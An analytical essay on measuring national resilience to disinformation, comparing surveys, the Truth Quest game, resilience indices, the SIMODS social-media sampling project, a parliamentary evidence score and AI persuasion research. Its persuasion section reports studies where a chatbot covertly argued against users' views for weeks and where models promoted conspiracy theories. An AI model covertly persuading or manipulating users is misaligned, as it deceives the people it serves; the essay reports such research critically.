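Before the game, players said how confident they were that they could recognise false content. Lesher and colleagues worded this question to match the 2018 European survey from which Labarre takes his figures for disorientation. Confident players scored 61% and the others 60%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the pattern was the same in all 21 countries. Men were seven percentage points more likely than women to be confident, and people under 25 were 18 points more likely than those over 64, but neither group was noticeably better at the game.

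This finding weakens the case for reading disorientation as a lack of skill. In 2018 Romanians were almost as confident as Finns, and the index doesn't show whether the Romanians' confidence was justified. Disorientation may still matter as a feeling, since people who doubt their own judgement might stop following the news. The test also compared individuals, so countries with more confident populations could still be more skilled on average, even though confident people within each country are not.

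Truth Quest's ranking of countries has a weakness too, because it depends on how many of the claims are false. A player who suspects everything gets every false claim right. Finnish players spotted 82% of satire and 74% of disinformation, but recognised only 56% of true claims, no better than average. Americans recognised 63% of true claims, more than anyone else, yet Swissinfo's *Swiss found to be gullible regarding fake news* puts the United States in the bottom third overall. If nearly all the claims had been true, the United States would have ranked above Finland.

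To keep the test fair across countries, the designers also left out well-known or controversial subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine, even though people would need good judgement on such subjects in a crisis. Players found claims written by AI easier to judge than those written by people, but the AI was GPT-4, a 2023 model, so this result is a poor guide to current models.

The test and the indices sometimes disagree, so the choice between them can change how resilient a country appears. Humprecht and colleagues placed Switzerland in their most resilient group, but Swissinfo reports that it came third from last in Truth Quest. Both results could be correct. Good public broadcasting and low polarisation might mean that few falsehoods reach a country's citizens, who then get little practice in spotting them.

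The OECD was still presenting the 2024 figures on its website in August 2026, and there is no sign of a second round. A more recent ranking, the *Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), covers 47 countries in its expanded version. It scores countries on media freedom, education and trust between people, which should help people judge information, but despite its name it doesn't test how well they do so.

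### Distrust that the media deserve

Labarre's index counts all distrust of the news media as vulnerability. This makes sense in Denmark, where the main outlets are mostly reliable, but less in a country where the government controls them, because people there have good reason to distrust them. *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (Peißker, Cowburn and Klinger, 2025) describes how Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, gained control of most of the country's media after 2010, partly through friendly businessmen who bought up outlets.

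If Hungarians had trusted their news media as much as Danes trusted theirs, and nothing else had changed, Hungary's vulnerability score would have dropped from 3.92 to about 0.8, below Poland's 1.44. Propaganda that succeeded in raising trust in the media would therefore have made Hungary appear less vulnerable.

The same problem affects Humprecht and colleagues' index. Peißker and colleagues extended it to Poland, Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia, using data from up to 2020. Poland gained points for having the highest media trust of the four, although its journalism had lost more independence than journalism in Czechia or Slovakia. Poland and Hungary also gained points for their large shared audiences. They deserved these points, but only because their most popular channels, TVN in Poland and RTL Klub in Hungary, were foreign-funded broadcasters that the governments did not control.

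To fix this, they add a measure of media capture, meaning how far politicians control the media, and use it to reduce the credit a country receives for trust. They also add a measure of civil society. Hungary then falls to the bottom of the ranking. The revised model explains 95% of the variation in exposure to disinformation, up from 86%, but it uses ten predictors for 20 countries, so a close fit was likely anyway.

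The remedy seems right in principle, but it brings back the question of who judges what is reliable. The ratings of media capture come from academic experts, and a government with a low rating will say the experts are biased. A test like Truth Quest could help by showing whether distrustful people judge claims better. Players who trusted news on social media a lot scored 54%, while those who trusted it little or not at all scored 62%. Nobody has published the same comparison for government-controlled television.

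### How much each part should count

Adding three z-scores gives them equal weight, which is a choice that can affect how countries rank. In 2018 Swedes reported little disinformation and trusted their news media, yet more of them than average felt disoriented. Romanians reported more disinformation and trusted their news media less, but fewer of them than average felt disoriented. With equal weights, Sweden (−1.83) is clearly less vulnerable than Romania (−0.33). Counting disorientation double would reverse their order, with Romania at −1.65 and Sweden at −0.99.

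Surveys cannot determine which weighting is correct. One could choose the weights that best predict how countries perform in a crisis, but few crises have affected many countries at once, and the pandemic shows how much the answer can depend on when performance is measured. This problem is common in composite indices, which combine several indicators into one score. *Quantifying the impact of sampling error in composite index construction*, a study of indices of social vulnerability, found that choices of method shape the scores as much as real conditions do. At a minimum, the makers of an index should publish its components, as Labarre does, and show which countries change rank when the weights change.

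### Carnegie's baselines

Wanless and colleagues avoid the problem by not proposing a score. They reviewed 133 existing indices and, with 33 researchers from 20 countries, drew up 124 things that one might measure. To stay on the list, a factor had to be feasible to measure, repeatable, quantifiable and comparable across cultures. The Carnegie Endowment sorts the survivors into sixteen subcategories under three headings:

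- **People:** demographics, and capacity, which means skills such as literacy and numeracy.
- **Technologies:** the devices people own, the communication services available to them, the services they use, infrastructure, and outages.
- **Outputs:** advertising, content moderation, requests that platforms remove or restrict content, surveillance, the media available, media closures and mergers, news consumption, website use, and trends in news topics.

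The factors are meant to be read together. Census data might show that 8% of a country's people speak a minority language, and a list of news outlets might show that no outlet publishes in that language. If website data also showed that these people get their news from a neighbouring state, the government would have found an unmet need and a possible route for foreign interference.

Hardly any of the factors require judging whether content is true. Wanless and colleagues explain that there is too much content to assess, much of it is private, and assessments can be biased and are easy to politicise, as has happened to research on disinformation. A government and its critics could accept the same count of newspaper closures, for example, without agreeing on whether what the newspapers printed was true.

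However, researchers can't use the framework to tell whether an information ecosystem is healthy. Two countries could have the same literacy rate, broadband access and number of newspapers, even if the newspapers in one of them print mostly rumours. For some factors, it isn't clear whether a higher number is better or worse. If platforms remove twice as many posts as last year, users may have become more abusive, moderators may have become stricter, or the government may be censoring its opponents. Carnegie acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified the conditions for a healthy ecosystem, and leaves the weighting of factors to future work. It is sensible to collect data before deciding what they mean, but in the meantime a government can't use the framework to tell whether its country is more secure than last year.

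Much of the data doesn't exist yet. The OECD has tested adults' literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, but few countries have taken part more than twice. The United States, France and Canada publish figures on wiretaps, while Singapore and India do not. Gaps like these are unlikely to be random, since a government that spies heavily on its citizens has good reason not to publish the figures.

As of March 2026, few countries, if any, had a full picture of their information ecosystem, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Information Environment Project*. Carnegie planned to recruit a team in each country to find out what data exist and how to fill the gaps. Some countries have a partial picture. *How to assess national resilience to online misinformation*, by NORDIS and DIGIRES, two projects of the European Digital Media Observatory, compares Finland and Lithuania on 30 indicators.

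The Lithuanian Ministry of Culture's *Media Literacy Study 2026* (2026) found that one in three residents had encountered misinformation, and that two-thirds of those had believed it at the time. Asking whether people believed a false story is more useful than asking only whether they saw one, but the survey can't count people who still believe the story, because they don't know it is false. A later rise in the share who report having believed misinformation could therefore mean that Lithuanians are believing more false stories or that they are discovering more of them to be false afterwards.

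## Measuring what circulates, how politicians argue and how people respond

Researchers can avoid this limitation of surveys by studying what people see and do instead of asking for their impressions. A sample of posts includes the false ones whether or not anybody noticed they were false, and researchers can draw the same kind of sample a year later to measure change. However, somebody has to decide which posts are false.

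### How SIMODS samples social media

The most ambitious attempt in Europe is probably SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a project of the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. It covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* gives the results for October 2025.

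The researchers began with about 100 search terms per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the terms were neutral, such as "Covid-19". The others were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misleading claims, such as "climate scam". The researchers gathered about 3.3 million posts with some 18 billion views in total.

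A language model then removed posts on unrelated matters, such as celebrity gossip. The researchers drew a random sample of 500 of the remaining posts for each platform in each country, weighted by views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be selected as one with 10,000, so the sample reflects what people saw more than what they posted.

In each country a professional fact-checker labelled every post, and a second one independently checked a fifth of them. The two agreed on 85% of the posts. Many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or "unverifiable", which usually means that it expresses an opinion. These disagreements don't affect the result, because the researchers count both kinds as legitimate:

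prevalence = mis/disinformation / (mis/disinformation + credible + unverifiable)

A sample with 100 false or misleading posts, 180 credible ones and 120 opinions would therefore have a prevalence of 100 / 400 = 25%. The formula omits abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which feed a misleading narrative without stating anything clearly false. The last column of this table treats mis/disinformation, abusive posts and borderline posts as problematic and gives their combined share of all five kinds of post.

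| Platform | Prevalence | 95% interval | All problematic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% | 4.1% |

Omitting borderline and abusive posts from the formula noticeably changes the result. If they were included in the denominator only, TikTok's prevalence would be about 19%. The averages also combine countries with very different rates. On TikTok, prevalence was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain. Health claims made up 43% of the mis/disinformation, and the most common message was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases.

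### How far to trust the figures

The first wave, in Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025), covered March and April 2025. Between the two waves, prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and it did not change significantly on the other four platforms. However, only TikTok and YouTube gave the researchers access to their data interfaces in time for the second wave, so some of the rise may come from the new way of collecting posts.

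The choice of search terms adds uncertainty that the intervals in the table leave out. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) estimates this uncertainty for the first wave by repeatedly drawing random sets of terms from the list and recalculating prevalence. The interval for TikTok widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%, which includes the October figure. Both waves used much the same search method, so the error from an unlucky choice of terms would partly cancel out in a comparison between them, but it would still distort the prevalence estimate for each wave.

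The measured level may also be too high, because when the fact-checkers tested ambiguous and misleading terms, they dropped any that didn't turn up a viral false post in the first 20 results. A random sample of posts on the same topics would probably contain less mis/disinformation.

Only the platforms can supply such a sample, and LinkedIn was the only one that did, although the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to request public data. X rejected the request in January 2025 and had not answered an appeal by February 2026. None of the six platforms had replied to a request for data on what accounts earn from their posts. Science Feedback has called for a permanent monitoring panel, but it does not appear to have published a third wave.

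The researchers also compared accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods with reliable ones. Per follower, a post from an unreliable account got about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares on YouTube, 10 times as many on X and twice as many on TikTok. Science Feedback calls this the "misinformation premium" and reads it as a sign that the platforms' algorithms amplify misleading content.

Part of the premium arises because unreliable accounts are usually smaller, and small accounts tend to get more reactions per follower. When the researchers compared YouTube accounts of similar size, the ratio fell to between about two and seven. The remaining gap could be due to algorithms or to users' taste for sensational posts, and reaction counts can't separate the two.

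### One view in four, or one in eighty

The 25% prevalence on TikTok is a share of posts on five contentious topics, not of everything people watch. SIMODS doesn't measure how much of all viewing those topics account for. If they accounted for 5%, mis/disinformation would make up 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25% of all views. Someone who watched 160 videos would see eight on these topics, two of them false or misleading.

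A health ministry that wants to know what people learn about vaccines on TikTok should use the 25% figure. The 1.25% figure better indicates how much of what people watch is false.

This difference explains part of the long dispute over how common misinformation is. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, largely because demand for misinformation limits its spread more than supply does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon accepts that AI systems can persuade people but thinks that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder.

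In the SIMODS data, fact-checkers found AI-generated images or video in 24% of the mis/disinformation on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. The first wave didn't measure AI content, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. These results are compatible with the 2023 argument, because AI content may have replaced older kinds of falsehood instead of adding to them, as one would expect if demand limits the total.

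However, a low average can hide heavy exposure among some users. If a tenth of users saw all the false videos, and everyone watched the same amount, one in eight of the videos those users saw would be false. SIMODS samples posts, not people, so it can't show whether this is happening. Harm also isn't proportional to views. The false reports of gunfire at Oxford Circus must have been a tiny share of what Londoners read that day, but they still helped cause a stampede.

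### How politicians argue

A country's information ecosystem also depends on how its leaders reason in public. Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, measure this with an Evidence-Minus-Intuition (EMI) score. They collected parliamentary speeches from 1946 to 2025, removed procedural remarks and divided the rest into 15 million short segments. The speeches come from the United States, Italy, Iceland, Poland, Turkey and Germany, with West Germany and reunified Germany counted separately to make seven countries.

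They score each segment in two ways. In the first, three language models rate how much the segment relies on evidence and how much on intuition, and the researchers subtract the intuition rating from the evidence rating. In the second, another model converts the segment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers compare this list with the lists for 15 evidence terms, such as "investigation" and "examine", and 15 intuition terms. They put the two results on a common scale and average them.

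To validate the score, they used 592 segments that people had rated for earlier research on the US Congress. Given one segment that people considered evidence-based and one that they didn't, the score ranks the first higher 82.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a good result, but a check on American speeches doesn't show that the score works equally well in Icelandic or Turkish.

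Aroyehun and colleagues then compared each country's yearly average with its Deliberative Democracy Index, which is based on experts' ratings of elections and public debate. The correlation was positive in every country, from 0.36 in West Germany to 0.59 in Turkey. For all the countries together it was only 0.21, so the score seems to be a better guide to change within a country than to differences between countries.

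The researchers adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. After these adjustments, a higher EMI score predicted a better democracy rating a year later (a coefficient of 0.116), and a better democracy rating predicted a higher EMI score a year later (0.265). Better debate may improve democracy, democracy may improve debate, or something else, such as a slide towards authoritarian rule, may change both.

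The two measures also overlap, because the experts who compile the democracy index consider whether politicians give reasons for their positions, which is close to what the EMI score measures. A second finding is less circular. Countries had more transparent and predictable laws in years when their EMI score was higher, even after the researchers controlled for the democracy rating, judicial independence and national income.

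Aroyehun and colleagues make clear that the score measures an argument's style, not its truth. A minister who quoted invented crime figures would probably score higher than one who truthfully said that people in her town were frightened. The researchers also think good debate needs intuition as well as evidence, so the highest score isn't necessarily the best. If parties knew somebody was tracking the score, they could raise it by adding statistics of any quality to their speeches.

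### Putting numbers on the five proposed metrics

Neither SIMODS nor the EMI score measures what happens after people encounter a falsehood. Some of the five metrics in *The Generative AI Paradox* would measure this, although each needs data that researchers mostly don't have yet.

Researchers could measure authenticity coverage by checking each item in a sample like the SIMODS one for a verifiable record of origin. Coverage is probably low, since only 16.5% of the AI-generated mis/disinformation that SIMODS found had even a visible label. Even with high coverage, a genuine photograph with a verifiable record can still mislead if someone gives it a false caption.

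Measuring correction latency requires repeated polls after a fake appears, and the result depends on what share of people must recognize the fake. If 80% of the people who saw a fake video know after four hours that it is fake, but it takes two days to reach 90%, the latency is four hours if the threshold is 80% and two days if it is 90%. Researchers would also need to know whether the correction reached the people who saw the fake. To measure attribution stability, an agency could run harmless test campaigns every year, change its methods each time, and record how many campaigns are traced back to it by outside investigators.

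Verification load is easier to work through with numbers. Imagine an insurer that receives 10,000 photographs of damage a month, of which 100 are fake. Its software flags 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine photographs, and an employee spends half an hour on each one it flags:

- 90 fakes take 45 hours;
- 198 genuine photographs take 99 hours;
- the total load is 144 hours a month.

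More than two-thirds of the work falls on honest customers, even though the software is right about 98% of the time. The insurer could cut the load to zero by checking nothing, so anyone who reports the load should also report how many fakes get through, which is ten a month in this example. *The Generative AI Paradox* calls the extra cost of establishing what is true an "epistemic tax". Measuring it across a country would require similar figures from courts, newsrooms, banks and insurers.

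### What a persuasion test can show

Researchers have studied manipulation susceptibility much more than the other four metrics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 20,000 text conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the models moved people's views about five points more than the experts did, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

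A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, helps explain the difference. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

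These people seemed easy to sway in the open conversation but hard to sway in the covert test, so a study that ran only one of the two would have missed the difference. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference must come from the type of persuasion. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by separating two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it.

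The average effect of persuasion on a population is the share of people it reaches multiplied by its effect on each of them. If 2% of voters had the open conversation, average opinion would move by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. If 40% used the covert chatbot, it would move by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points. These shares are invented, but they illustrate how covert persuasion by a popular chatbot could matter as much as open persuasion. The experiment also concerned a policy on which people already had a view, and they might be easier to sway about a bank or a disease they had never thought about.

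Susceptibility depends on the AI as well as on the people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants. Of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. Belief rose substantially, but much less when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information. A country's susceptibility score could therefore get worse when a new model came out, even if its citizens were as careful as before.

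Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the increase in belief. If epistemic security is defined as resilience, tests of it should include a correction step, because a test that stops after the persuasion can't show whether people recover.

### Answers that nobody else sees

SIMODS samples public posts. When someone asks an AI assistant whether their bank is safe, only they see the answer, it has no view count, and their neighbour may get a different one. If people learn more from assistants and less from social media, the prevalence of misinformation could fall on every platform while the public became worse informed.

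Researchers could ask the main AI assistants the same few hundred questions every month and have fact-checkers grade the answers. This would catch common errors, but it would not show what an assistant tells a user when it draws on their earlier conversations. The companies have records of those conversations, but these are far more private than public posts, which most platforms have already failed to supply. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their conversations, though people who agree may not be typical users.

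In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) also warn that people may come to rely on AI systems with overlapping training data and similar aims, which would make a society's knowledge more uniform. A country with ten popular assistants might have fewer independent sources than it seems. If each assistant got 5% of questions wrong, but all ten gave the same wrong answers, users could not find the mistakes by comparing assistants. Graders should therefore record both how often each assistant is wrong and how often assistants make the same error.

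Marchal and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe quantifying collective epistemic health as "an open problem". One of their suggestions is to simulate a social network of AI agents before releasing a new system, to see, for example, whether the agents notice and undo an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event. Such a simulation would be easy to repeat, but someone would have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

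They also suggest following real users for long periods, because some effects, such as a loss of reasoning skills, may take years to appear. The assistants will have changed by then, but researchers could give people the same reasoning tests every year, whichever assistants they were using. The results would show whether people's skills had declined, though researchers would struggle to tell which assistant, if any, was responsible.
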